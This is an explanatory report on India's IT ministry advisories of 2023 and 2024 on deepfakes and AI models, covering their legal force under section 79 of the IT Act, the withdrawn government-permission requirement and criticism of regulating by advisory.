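# India's IT ministry advisories on AI and deepfakes: legal status and criticism

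## What are MeitY's advisories, and what did those of 2023 and 2024 demand?

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) administers the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main statute on online services. The ministry makes rules under the Act and also sends internet companies letters, called advisories, that set out what it expects of them. Between November 2023 and March 2024 it sent four that dealt with AI or with deepfakes, meaning synthetic video, images or audio that pass for recordings of real people. The best known, dated 1 March 2024, told companies to get the government's permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to users in India. The ministry replaced it two weeks later, but still issues advisories. A recent one, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), calls on platforms to share government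 takedown notices with the users whose posts are affected.

### Where an advisory stands in Indian law

Indian law on online speech has several levels, with the Constitution at the top. Article 19 guarantees citizens freedom of speech and allows only reasonable restrictions, imposed by law on listed grounds such as public order, defamation and the security of the state. Acts of Parliament, here the IT Act, rank below the Constitution. Next are the rules a ministry makes under a power granted by an Act, known as delegated legislation. A court can strike down an Act or a rule that breaches the Constitution, and it can also strike down a rule that exceeds the power granted by the parent Act. Advisories rank below rules. The IT Act does not define the term, and lawyers dispute what force such a letter has.

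The provision that gives the advisories their bite is section 79 of the IT Act. It protects intermediaries, which are services that receive, store or transmit material on behalf of others. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a law firm's note, gives search engines, web hosts, internet providers, social networks and online shops as typical examples. Under section 79(1) an intermediary is not liable for what its users post. This immunity, usually called safe harbour, has conditions:

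- The service must either do no more than give access to a communication system, or else stay out of the transmission itself: it may not start it, choose who receives it, or select or alter the content.
- It must observe "due diligence" and follow the guidelines that the government prescribes.
- It must not have conspired in or induced the unlawful act, and it must promptly take down unlawful material once it has actual knowledge of it. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, that means knowledge from a court order or a government notification.

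A platform that loses safe harbour can no longer defend itself by arguing that the content was somebody else's, but a prosecutor or an injured person still has to show that the platform broke some other law.

It is unsettled whether a chatbot is an intermediary, because it composes its answers, while a web host only stores customers' files. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported that the government told Parliament in July 2026 that this depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. Section 79 may also change. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) describes proposals to make platforms liable for content that their algorithms drive.

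Section 87 lets the government make rules to carry out the purposes of the Act. It lists particular subjects the rules may cover, including the guidelines that intermediaries must follow to keep safe harbour. The government must publish the rules in the official Gazette and lay them before each House of Parliament for thirty days. Parliament can amend or annul the rules if both Houses agree.

The ministry used this power to make the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules. Rule 3 sets out most of the due diligence that section 79 requires. Rule 3(1)(b) requires an intermediary to tell users its terms and make reasonable efforts to keep them from posting prohibited content. Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023), a government portal's copy of an official press release,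 gives the number of prohibited kinds as eleven. According to AZB & Partners' summary, these include impersonation, misinformation, copyright infringement, threats to the unity or security of India, and anything that violates any law in force. The list did not mention AI in 2023, and the ministry treated deepfakes as misinformation or impersonation.

Under rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the Rules loses the protection of section 79(1) and can be punished under any applicable law, including the IT Act and the penal code. The ministry therefore didn't need to set a penalty for ignoring an advisory. It could tell platforms that what it wanted was already part of their due diligence, and remind them of rule 7.

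### The two deepfake advisories of 2023

The ministry sent social media platforms an advisory on deepfakes on 7 November 2023, a day after a video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread across social media. Someone had used AI to put her likeness on footage of a British influencer of Indian origin entering a lift, according to Daily Excelsior's *Govt issues advisory to social media platforms over deepfakes*. Outlook Business' *Centre sends out advisory to social media intermediaries over deepfakes* mentions a similar advisory in February of that year.

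The November letter went to "significant social media intermediaries", which the IT Rules define by size. The government has set the threshold at five million registered users in India. FinTech BizNews' *Govt's advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023) lists the demands. Platforms were to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, act on them within the time limits of the IT Rules, keep users from hosting such material, and remove it within 36 hours of a report. The ministry reminded platforms that if they failed to comply, rule 7 would apply and they could lose the protection of section 79(1).

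Film Information's *GOVT. ORDERS REMOVAL OF DEEPFAKES WITHIN 24 HOURS OF COMPLAINT* (2023) and Campaign India's *Government issues advisory to social media platforms after Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake video* (2023) instead give the deadline as 24 hours. The IT Rules contained both figures at the time. Rule 3(1)(d) allowed 36 hours after a court order or a government notification. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) describes the old limit the same way. Rule 3(2)(b) allowed 24 hours when a person complained of intimate images or of impersonation, including morphed images. The minister of state for IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, applied the 36-hour limit to both kinds of report when he said that it started with a report from "either a user or government authority". The government announced 36 hours, but under the text of the Rules a victim's own complaint of impersonation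 fell under the 24-hour limit.

His account of rule 7 was also imprecise. In the statement carried by FinTech BizNews, he said it "empowers aggrieved individuals to take platforms to court", but the rule removes a defence, and the offence or claim has to come from another law. The letter also cited section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, according to Film Information. That section applies to the person who cheats, and a platform does not commit the offence merely by hosting the video.

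The second advisory, of 26 December 2023, followed a series of industry meetings that the ministry called Digital India Dialogues, and it went to all intermediaries regardless of size. Its main demand, as quoted by Vikaspedia, was that platforms state clearly in their terms of service what content rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, tell each user this at first registration, and repeat it "at every instance of login and while uploading/sharing information". Platforms also had to warn users of the penalties in the Indian Penal Code and the IT Act, and to state in their terms that they were obliged to report legal violations to the police.

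The press release presents all this as compliance with existing rules. But a prompt at every login goes well beyond the IT Rules, which required a platform to remind users of its terms only periodically, and at least once a year.

The release set no date for compliance. According to Mishra in *MeitY issues advisory to curb deepfakes & misinformation on social media*, the ministry said it would monitor what platforms did and amend the Rules further if necessary. In Parliament, the ministry used firmer language than the word "advisory" suggests. An answer in the upper house, Rajya Sabha (2024), describes the letter as "directing" intermediaries to align their terms with rule 3(1)(b), as part of a "zero tolerance policy" and to enforce "100% compliance".

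In January 2024 the ministry was apparently considering amending rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models. AZB & Partners report that it had spoken of doing so if the Digital India Act, which it had been working on to replace the older statute, took too long. The ministry then issued another advisory instead.

### Gemini and the letter of 1 March 2024

In late February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Chandrasekhar posted that the chatbot's response violated the IT Rules. The senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at an event a few days later that "racial biases and many other biases will not be tolerated". The ministry issued the advisory about a week after Chandrasekhar's post, according to a news report reposted as achiverai's *Under testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*. The ministry's top civil servant,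 S. Krishnan, gave a broader reason. He said that AI tools produced different results in different territories, which could become a serious concern ahead of the coming general election, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024). The two explanations are compatible, though the timing suggests that Gemini's response was the immediate cause.

The letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is two pages long and signed by the coordinator of the ministry's cyber law group. It opens as a continuation of the advisory of 26 December. (The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) dates that advisory to the 23rd, but the ministry's letter and its answer in Parliament both give the 26th.) The letter is addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms", but neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules define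 a platform.

The controversial demand was that platforms get "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, generative AI, software or algorithms available to users on the "Indian Internet". They also had to label the output as possibly fallible first. The letter contained no test of reliability, no application procedure and no deadline for the government to answer. The ministry also wanted platforms to prevent AI on their systems from letting users share unlawful content, and to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Synthetic media that could serve as misinformation had to carry a label or permanent metadata.

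The letter mixes advisory and mandatory wording. Companies are "advised" to ensure compliance, "must" have permission, and are finally "requested" to comply with immediate effect and to send the ministry an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days. The letter cites rule 3(1)(b) for unlawful content but no legal provision for the permission requirement. The threatened consequences, including prosecution, apply to breaches of the IT Act or the IT Rules, and the letter names no penalty for ignoring the advisory itself.

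Startups objected immediately, and Chandrasekhar replied on the social network X on 4 March. He wrote that the advisory was aimed at "significant and large platforms" and would not apply to startups, and that it was simply advice to companies putting under-tested AI on the public internet. AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY Advisory on AI Sparks Industry Debate Over Regulation Clarity* points out that the letter did not make that distinction. His categories were also as hard to apply as the letter's own. AZB & Partners observe that the IT Act and Rules define neither "large platform" nor "startup", and that a startup can have a very large user base. On the same day, Vaishnaw linked the advisory to significant social media intermediaries, the one size category that the Rules define. The ministry's next text included neither minister's account of who was covered.

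### What changed on 15 March

That text came on 15 March 2024, one day before the status reports were due. The ministry issued it "in suppression" (apparently meaning supersession) of the 1 March advisory, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content*. The December advisory remained in place. The March texts compare as follows.

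| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission before release, plus a label | A label before release | Permission dropped |
| Warning of fallibility | Label on possible unreliability; a "consent popup" as one way to inform users | Same label; a consent popup or an equivalent mechanism | Kept, slightly looser |
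| Synthetic content that could mislead | Label or permanent metadata tracing the tool, or the user, intermediary and first originator | Label or permanent metadata tracing the tool, and any user or computer that later alters the content | Reworded |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | The same, plus all other laws in force | Widened |
| Bias and electoral integrity | Systems must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten elections | Same | Kept |
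| Notice to users | Terms must state the consequences of dealing in unlawful information | Same | Kept |
| Status report | Within 15 days | None | Dropped |
| Start of compliance | Immediate | Immediate | Kept |

MeitY dropped the permission requirement and the status report, the two demands that would have involved the government in each release. This made a large practical difference to a company with a finished product, which could launch with a warning instead of waiting for an approval that had no procedure. Much else remained, and Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* judged that the remaining obligations were unchanged and only the language was softer. That is nearly right, but it misses the reference to all other laws in force.

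Commentaries disagree about how the revision changed the tracing of synthetic content. JSA read it as extending the requirement, so that the metadata must identify both the first originator and anyone who later modifies the material. The summaries by AZB & Partners and the legal site IPRMENTLAW mention the later modifier but not the first originator, and the passages quoted in Outlook Business don't mention a first originator either. The ministry seems to have replaced the requirement to identify the first originator with one to identify the later modifier. That would still be demanding, since the metadata has to survive editing and identify the person who did it.

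Sources conflict more sharply over who received the revised text. Mondaq reports that it went to eight large services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. The ministry may well have sent it only to those eight, although the text addresses all intermediaries and platforms. Mondaq also says the eight still needed permission for untested models. This contradicts AZB & Partners, JSA and the press reports, which agree that the ministry removed the permission requirement for everyone, and it probably repeats Chandrasekhar's interpretation of the earlier letter.

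The ministry continued to treat the 15 March 2024 text as current. Mondaq's *New MeitY advisory seeks prompt removal of prohibited content from platforms* describes a later advisory in which the ministry wrote that it was continuing those of 26 December 2023 and 15 March 2024. The labelling demand eventually became law through the ordinary process of amending the IT Rules, with the amendments notified on 10 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains that they require labels and provenance markers on synthetic material and cut the deadline for removing flagged unlawful content to three hours. The ministry named its legal power for these amendments, which it had not done in the letters of March 2024. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* traces them to section 87, including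 the clause on guidelines for intermediaries.

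## Were the advisories binding, and did the ministry have the power to make these demands?

An advisory from the ministry is very probably not binding by itself, but several of the advisories' demands repeated duties that were already binding on platforms under the IT Rules. Much of the disagreement about the advisories' legal status comes from confusing the force of an advisory with the force of the duties it repeats. None of the lawyers who commented on the advisories cites a court ruling on them, so the arguments rest on the text of the IT Act and on judgments about other kinds of official circular.

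### Why an advisory has no force of its own

Under section 79(2)(c) of the IT Act, an intermediary that wants safe harbour must observe due diligence and follow any other guidelines the central government may "prescribe". Section 2, as reproduced in the Income Tax Department's *Information Technology Act, 2000*, defines "prescribed" as "prescribed by rules made under this Act". On that definition, section 79 does not require intermediaries to follow guidelines in a ministry letter unless the government has put them into a rule.

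A government lawyer could object that the Act defines "prescribed", while section 79 uses "prescribe", and that for some other terms, such as "access" and "verify", the Act expressly extends the definition to grammatical variations. This argument is weak because section 87(2)(zg), as given in Lawgist's *Power of Central Government to make rules*, lists the guidelines that intermediaries must observe under section 79(2) among the subjects for rules. The government has acted on the same reading. In April 2011 it notified its guidelines for intermediaries in the Gazette as rules, and cited both provisions in the opening lines of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (2011).

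The IT Rules provide for advisories in one place, rule 13, which allows guidance and advisories to publishers, including news sites and streaming services. JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) cited this rule but concluded only that it was "unclear" whether the ministry could issue advisories on AI governance. The case against the ministry seems stronger than that, because the drafters knew how to write a power to issue advisories, and the one JSA found does not cover intermediaries. Apar Gupta, a co-founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the Act neither defines "advisory" nor gives the ministry residual powers, meaning a general authority to fill gaps in the statute by letter.

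A separate, constitutional argument is that advisories are not "law" under Article 19(2), the clause that permits restrictions on speech. SFLC.in (2026), an Indian digital rights organisation, cites the Supreme Court of India's *Bijoe Emmanuel & Ors. Vs. State of Kerala & Ors* (1986) for this point. In that case, a school had expelled three children, Jehovah's Witnesses who stood for the national anthem but would not sing it. The education authorities relied on two circulars from the state's director of public instruction. The Court held that a restriction on the freedoms in Article 19 must rest on a law with statutory force and "not a mere executive or departmental instruction". The circulars had no statutory basis, so the Court ordered the authorities to readmit the children.

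The holding also covers Article 19(1)(g), the freedom to carry on a trade or business, which a demand for permission to launch a product clearly affects. Only citizens have these freedoms, so a foreign company such as Google might struggle to invoke them, but an Indian founder or user would be better placed to do so. The judgment is much less useful against a letter that only repeats the IT Rules, because the restriction then comes from the Rules.

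A closer precedent is the Supreme Court of India's *Gulf Goans Hotels Co. Ltd. v. Union of India* (2014). The appellants had official permission to build their hotels and beach houses in Goa, between 90 and 200 metres from the high tide line. But the authorities ordered demolition under central government guidelines from the 1980s that barred most construction within 500 metres. The Court set the orders aside because the government had not issued the guidelines in the President's name or authenticated them in the set manner, as Article 77 of the Constitution requires. The government had also not published them in the Gazette, the default channel when a statute names no other. The Court held that without those steps, the guidelines amounted to an "expression of opinion" and the government could not enforce them against the owners.

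The letter of 1 March 2024 looks much the same in form. Nothing in its text shows that the ministry issued it in the President's name or notified it in the Gazette. But the Court also found no clear command in the Goa guidelines, whereas MeitY wrote that the release of unreliable models "must" have explicit permission. The Court distinguished a 2003 case about a government letter that also did not use the President's name. In that case, the government had been exercising a power under section 34 of the Air Corporations Act, 1953. A ministry letter could therefore have legal force if a section of the IT Act authorised it, though Indian courts have not been consistent about how far instructions with statutory backing bind. The March letter cites no such section, and none of the commentators has found one.

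An advisory could also conflict with the Act. Under a rule in a 2013 volume of Supreme Court of India judgments, executive instructions without statutory force cannot override law, and courts cannot enforce circulars or guidelines contrary to statute. Section 79(1), set out in UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, grants immunity subject only to the two sub-sections that follow it. An advisory that added another condition would narrow the immunity Parliament granted.

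### The government's case

The ministry's best argument is that platforms already have due diligence obligations, so an advisory reminding them of these doesn't need to be binding. The ministry began the March letter by stating that platforms were failing to meet these obligations. The lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, takes roughly this view of the replacement letter of 15 March, much of which she reads as an explanation of rule 3. In her view, the letter itself may not be binding, but a platform that disregards it may also be breaching the due diligence rules, which the government can enforce.

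Tripathy's argument can be extended. Section 79(2)(c) requires due diligence as well as obedience to prescribed guidelines, and the due diligence requirement doesn't contain the word "prescribe". Due diligence is a flexible term, so a court deciding whether a platform had made reasonable efforts against deepfakes might treat an official warning about them as evidence of what a careful platform would have done. That seems right for a warning about a known harm. It seems unlikely to work for a different kind of duty, such as applying to the ministry before releasing a product, because the government has already spelled out in rule 3 what due diligence consists of.

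In Parliament, Chandrasekhar described the advisory of 26 December 2023 as more than a reminder. He told the lower house on 7 February 2024 that the ministry had "directed" intermediaries, through the advisory, to comply with the prescribed due diligence, and that failure would result in an intermediary "automatically losing exemption from liability" (MeitY, *Action Against Deepfakes*, 2024). It is unclear whether he meant failure to perform the due diligence in the Rules, in which case he was restating rule 7, or failure to do what the advisory demanded, in which case he was claiming a power that section 79 does not give.

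His answer to the upper house two days later points towards the broader meaning. In MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), he said that the ministry was monitoring compliance with the IT Rules "and the direction given in the advisory", which treats the letter as something to obey in addition to the Rules. One of the directions was to take "additional measures" against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. He also told both houses that platforms must "ensure" that users do not share prohibited content. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) describes rule 3(1)(b) as requiring reasonable efforts, which is a considerably lighter duty.

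Both answers predate the March letters. In March, according to JSA, Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar each confirmed that the letter of 1 March was not binding and only encouraged voluntary compliance, to protect companies from legal action by consumers. Mondaq reports that Vaishnaw described the letter as guidance on testing products before launch, not as a regulatory framework. None of these statements settles the law. A minister cannot turn a letter into a rule by calling it a direction in Parliament, and Tripathy points out that Chandrasekhar's posts on X had no statutory effect either. But the statements do show that the government was inconsistent about the status of its own letters.

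The ministry could also have explained the advisories to the Delhi High Court, where two petitioners were seeking action on deepfakes. The court's 21 November order in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024) reproduces the relevant portion of the ministry's status report, which lists research projects on detecting fake speech and video, along with three committees on AI and deepfakes. That portion does not mention the advisories or any direction to comply with them. The court told the deepfake committee to hear from platforms and victims and to report, preferably within three months.

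Some law firms left open whether the advisories were binding. Mondaq found "uncertainty" because the letter that Vaishnaw described as guidance also reminded intermediaries of their due diligence and the risk of prosecution. S&R Associates, in a note on Chambers, observe that Vaishnaw called only the 1 March letter non-binding, and that nobody said the same of its replacement, the 15 March letter. This is a fair reason for a law firm to be careful with a client, but it is a weak legal argument, because Vaishnaw's remark was not what made the 1 March letter non-binding. If that letter did not bind because no section authorised it and no rule contained it, the 15 March letter does not bind for the same reasons.

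### Permission, and the models it was meant for

The permission requirement raises the sharpest question about the ministry's power. Sinha objects that the ministry cited no law that gave it the power to demand prior approval. Sinha describes advisories as only clarifying existing provisions, and there was no provision on approval of AI models. Tripathy calls the requirement arguably an overreach, since it would have created a licensing system for AI without any enabling provision in the Act. Meghna Bal has also criticised it as unlawful licensing.

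The omission is more significant because the Act does contain a licensing system, which covers the Certifying Authorities that issue electronic signature certificates. Section 2 defines "licence" as a licence granted to a Certifying Authority under section 24, so the definition extends to nobody else. Parliament set up this system in the statute itself, with a Controller to supervise the authorities.

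Chandrasekhar gave a different purpose for permission in a post on 4 March. As Sinha reports it, he said that platforms putting under-tested AI on the public internet could protect themselves from liability by seeking permission first. Sinha replies that no identified provision lets the government protect a platform that is supposedly breaking the law. It is also unclear why startups, which Chandrasekhar had just excluded from the advisory, should be denied this protection. Section 79 supports Sinha's objection about the government's power, since immunity under that section depends on the platform's role and conduct, and official approval is not among the conditions.

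Imposing the same requirement by a notified rule would at least have avoided the objections about form. The ministry could have argued that the permission requirement was a guideline under section 87(2)(zg), so that a company could still launch without permission and would only lose safe harbour. The counterargument is that this power concerns how intermediaries handle other people's content, and using it to decide which software may reach the public would stretch it a long way. Even a properly notified rule is invalid if it exceeds the Act or breaches the Constitution, and the Bombay High Court struck down a properly notified amendment to rule 3(1)(b)(v) in September 2024. The IT Rules as a whole were also under challenge when the March letter went out, with 17 petitions pending by Sinha's count.

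A rule would also have needed definitions. No Indian law defines "under-tested" or "unreliable", and Sinha adds that neither term has a clearly accepted meaning in the scientific literature. According to Tripathy, a testing standard, a certification scheme, recognised laboratories or a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for trying out new products) would have given the terms a meaning. India had none of these for AI. Tripathy also notes that even the most widely used AI tools keep changing and have margins of error. Taken literally, "unreliable" therefore covered every chatbot on the market, and a company had no way to show that its model fell outside the category.

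The government knew that it lacked a system for testing and certifying AI. In September 2023 it had set up an advisory group on AI regulation, whose terms of reference, annexed to the Delhi High Court's order, include formulating "testing and certification mechanisms". In November 2024 the government's lawyer told the court that the group's report was still under examination. The ministry had thus made permission depend on reliability while its own advisers were still supposed to be working out how to test for it.

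The vague terms mattered less after the ministry dropped the permission requirement on 15 March, but they still determined when a warning label was required. S&R Associates also list "bias", "discrimination" and "inherent fallibility" as terms whose meaning remained unclear.

### What a platform risked by ignoring the letter

Suppose a social network with ten million registered users in India and its own chatbot received the letter of 1 March 2024 and acted on none of its demands. A user then makes and posts a fake video of a politician, who sues the network. The network pleads section 79, and the court has to decide whether it met the conditions for safe harbour, including the due diligence required by the Rules as they stood at the time. The table shows what the network's position would have been on each demand, for content that users post.

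| Demand of 1 March 2024 | Support in the Act or Rules at that date | Could ignoring it cost safe harbour? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not let users share unlawful content through AI | Rule 3(1)(b), as a duty of reasonable efforts | Yes, if the network made no reasonable efforts |
| Permit no bias or discrimination | None for bias in a model; rule 3(1)(b) covers some abusive posts, such as gender-based harassment | Only through failures over such posts |
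| Permit no threat to elections | Partial: rule 3(1)(b) covers misinformation | Yes for misinformation, otherwise no |
| Get government permission for unreliable models | None | No |
| Label output as possibly unreliable | None | No |
| Tell users the consequences of dealing in unlawful content | Rule 3, including a reminder at least once a year | Yes |
| Label synthetic media or embed metadata | No general duty; a limited duty on large platforms to trace originators | No |
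| Send a status report within 15 days | None that the ministry cited | No |

In the rows marked yes, the risk comes from failing to perform the duty, not from ignoring the advisory. A network that already had adequate terms of service and a working moderation system could have ignored the advisory without weakening its defence.

The first demand was also stricter than the rule. The ministry told platforms to "ensure" that AI on their systems does not permit users to share unlawful content, which no moderation system can promise. A platform that made a serious effort to stop unlawful videos but missed one would have failed the letter's standard, though it could still have satisfied the rule.

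The letter's demand on bias goes furthest beyond the Rules, since nothing in rule 3 makes an intermediary answerable for a model's bias. Tripathy accepts that the reference to elections mostly restates the existing rule on misinformation, but she calls the bias requirement onerous and says it lacks the detail needed for compliance. Bias can enter at any stage from design to deployment, and some of it appears only once people use a model in a particular context. One of her examples is grammatical gender. Most Indian languages assign a gender to nouns, so a model may give a gendered answer where the user expected a neutral one, and a method for detecting bias in English will not work in these languages.

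The Rules already contained a duty loosely similar to the labelling demand. PRS Legislative Research's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* summarises it as a duty on the largest platforms to enable identification of the first originator of information "under certain conditions". The ministry told the upper house that this duty served law enforcement and was tied to listed subjects, including state security, public order, rape and child sexual abuse material. The letter was broader, applying to anything that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake. It was also less strict in one respect, as its phrasing seems to allow a label that shows only that the content is synthetic, without identifying anyone. A missing label broke no rule in March 2024, but it could now, because the amendments of February 2026 made labelling part of an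 intermediary's due diligence.

The ministry's summary of the Rules lists no duty to submit a status report on how a company has responded to a letter. The closest duty it lists is to give law enforcement agencies information or assistance within 72 hours, for verifying identities, investigating offences and dealing with cyber security incidents.

### The chatbot's own answers

If the politician instead sues over something the chatbot wrote, the network would have to show that its own model's answer came from a third party, because section 79(1) protects an intermediary against liability for "third party information".

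The Act's definitions leave it arguable whether a network is an intermediary for its chatbot's replies. Section 2(1)(w) covers anyone who provides "any service" with respect to a record on another person's behalf. It defines an intermediary "with respect to any particular electronic records", so the same network can be an intermediary for a user's post but not for its chatbot's reply. The definition of "originator" includes a person who "generates" an electronic message, which seems to describe the company running the model. But it also includes a person who causes someone else's system to generate one, and the network could argue that a user does this by typing a prompt. The network would still have to meet the condition in section 79(2) against selecting or altering content, which would be hard to do with a chatbot that composes its answers.

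Tripathy nevertheless treats OpenAI's ChatGPT as an intermediary to which the advisory applied directly. Chandrasekhar must have assumed something similar about Gemini when he said that its answer on Modi violated the IT Rules. If Google is an intermediary for Gemini's answers, the due diligence duties apply, but Google can also claim immunity for those answers if it meets the conditions. If it is not an intermediary for them, it faces ordinary liability for what Gemini writes, but rule 3 does not govern those answers and Google has no safe harbour to lose. The threat behind the letter of 1 March was therefore weakest for a chatbot's own output, which is what the letter was responding to.

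In July 2026 the government told Parliament that a chatbot's status depends on the service. The member who asked had also requested guidelines separating systems that give access to other people's content from systems that generate their own. The minister of state, Jitin Prasada, did not draw that distinction in the reply reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules*. He did say that the 2026 amendments require intermediaries to use technical tools to stop users from "creating, generating, modifying or disseminating" unlawful synthetic content. A duty to prevent creation makes most sense for a company that supplies the generating tool, so the government apparently regards at least some of those companies as intermediaries.

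## What do critics object to in regulating AI by advisory, and what is said in its favour?

Much of the criticism of MeitY's advisories doesn't depend on their legal force, because even a non-binding advisory can change what a company does. Critics object to the pressure the advisories put on platforms and to the ministry's habit of making demands without the publication and consultation that usually accompany a rule. The argument in their favour is that the ministry can issue an advisory quickly and withdraw it easily.

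### Why a company might comply anyway

A company offering a chatbot in India on 1 March 2024 would first have had to guess whether its product counted as "unreliable". Sinha thought such vague terms made meaningful compliance almost impossible. The company would also have faced a threat of prosecution, which MeitY extended to a platform's users. Its lawyers might well have concluded that several of the demands had no legal basis, but they could not have been sure which parts a court would read as restating the IT Rules. The company would probably have found out only when somebody sued or prosecuted it over a particular post.

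The company would then have weighed complying against going to court. A pop-up warning about unreliable output is easy to add, while a court challenge is slow and puts the company in a public dispute with its own regulator. The ministry can also make the case pointless by replacing the letter, as it did here after two weeks. Adding the pop-up is therefore the sensible choice even for a company that expects to win. The demand for a status report increased the pressure, since a company that had done nothing would have had to say so in writing.

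SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) argues that platforms facing open-ended liability will remove users' lawful speech to be safe, particularly speech critical of the government. A platform loses almost nothing by deleting one video, because the lost audience belongs to the person who posted it.

The ministry had set up no procedure for applying for the permission it demanded, so the cautious course was to hold the product back, which is easier for a large company than a small one. Karthik Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a May 2024 paper for a Singapore research institute, reports that startups warned the demand could kill their ventures and favour bigger firms. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW.

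There is little public evidence of what companies did after the March letters. The status reports would have been the obvious record, but the ministry dropped its demand for them. The clearest sign of pressure is the advice companies received. Lexplosion, an Indian compliance firm, wrote that intermediaries and platforms "must comply" with the 1 March advisory and submit their reports by 16 March. This was one adviser's reading, and it doesn't show whether any client complied.

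Experience with the advisory of 26 December 2023 counts against the pressure argument. Digital Watch's *Internet Freedom Foundation raises concerns over Indian IT Ministry's deepfake advisory* reports that Chandrasekhar found platforms' adherence inconsistent. He was arguing for new rules at the time, so he had a reason to describe compliance as poor. But if he was right, some platforms had decided they could ignore the advisory or follow only parts of it. The pressure argument is plausible, but it still lacks a documented case of a company holding back a product or removing a post because of the March letters.

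### Publication, consultation and Parliament

The procedural objections are easier to check, and the first is that the ministry did not reliably publish its letters. In December 2023 it issued a press release with extracts from an advisory but declined to share the full text, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023). The revised letter of March 2024 reportedly went to eight large services, although its text addressed every intermediary. A small hosting company was therefore supposed to comply immediately with a document it might know only from news reports and law firms' summaries. Publishing the letters in the Gazette would have given everyone the same text on the same day.

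The second objection concerns consultation. In a letter to the ministry, the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for extensive public consultation and complained that the government had not made clear what deepfake regulation would follow. It also warned of arbitrary censorship and of relying solely on automated monitoring. Digital Watch's summary doesn't date the advisory that the letter answered, but it was almost certainly the one of 26 December 2023. The summary describes an instruction to tell users about the content rules and the legal penalties, which was the main demand of that advisory and not of the November one. Hi-Network's *Internet Freedom Foundation raises concerns over Indian IT Ministry* (2024) carried the same report on 16 January 2024, which also fits the December date.

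The ministry could reply that it did consult, since its answer in the Rajya Sabha describes the Digital India Dialogues as consultations with industry and social media platforms. That is a fair reply as far as the platforms are concerned, but users and civil society groups had no draft to comment on. By its own account, the ministry met a higher standard with the IT Rules. It told the lower house, the Lok Sabha, that it had made them "after extensive public consultation with relevant stakeholders".

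The third objection, that advisories never go before Parliament, seems the weakest in practice, because even a notified rule takes effect without a vote, and members of Parliament questioned the ministry about the December advisory within weeks. But they had no set procedure for annulling it, which matters most when an advisory demands something as drastic as licensing.

Chandrasekhar's posts on X caused a more practical problem. His exemption for startups was not in the letter itself, so a startup that relied on it had only a minister's post to show a court. A later minister could take a different view, and by July 2026 someone else held the office.

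Users have the hardest time challenging an advisory. A person whose video a platform removes will usually see a notice about the platform's terms of service, and may never learn that a ministry letter prompted the removal. SFLC.in cites two recent directions to companies from the Department of Telecommunications, which is under a different ministry. One was to pre-install Sanchar Saathi, a government app, on phones, and the other was to tie messaging accounts to a SIM card. The department held no public consultation, and people found out through journalists and online creators. SFLC.in argues that people cannot go to court over directions they have never heard of. A notified rule solves only part of this problem, because individual takedown orders under the rule can still be secret. The Internet Freedom Foundation says that the person whose content is removed often gets neither a copy of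 the order nor a hearing.

### The case for a letter

The best argument for advisories is speed. Voting in India's general election began on 19 April 2024, seven weeks after the first March letter. The ministry later took about four months to bring its labelling rules from draft into force, so on that timetable a rule drafted in March 2024 would have come too late. But the government was partly responsible for the urgency. Vaishnaw had announced plans for deepfake regulation in November 2023, and JURIST found at the end of December that no concrete draft had appeared. On the same timetable, a draft published in late November could have been in force by late March.

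Nachiappan defends the ministry's approach, reading the withdrawal of the permission demand as evidence of a nimble government that deals with problems as they arise and avoids regulation that could stifle innovation. *India's foray into regulating AI* (2024), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also approves of the revision and calls the ministry's approach "rather balanced". The ministry reversed the demand in two weeks, which would have been much harder with an Act of Parliament.

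But a government can withdraw a published draft just as easily, and a draft does less harm because nobody has to obey it. Sinha recalls that the government released a draft National Encryption Policy in 2015 and withdrew it within a month, blaming a junior officer for the drafting. The March letter, by contrast, demanded immediate compliance. Consultation also tends to catch faults like the letter's, which startups pointed out within days. Nachiappan praises the government's retreat, but he criticises the letter's vagueness and says that the government's clarifications "muddied the waters further".

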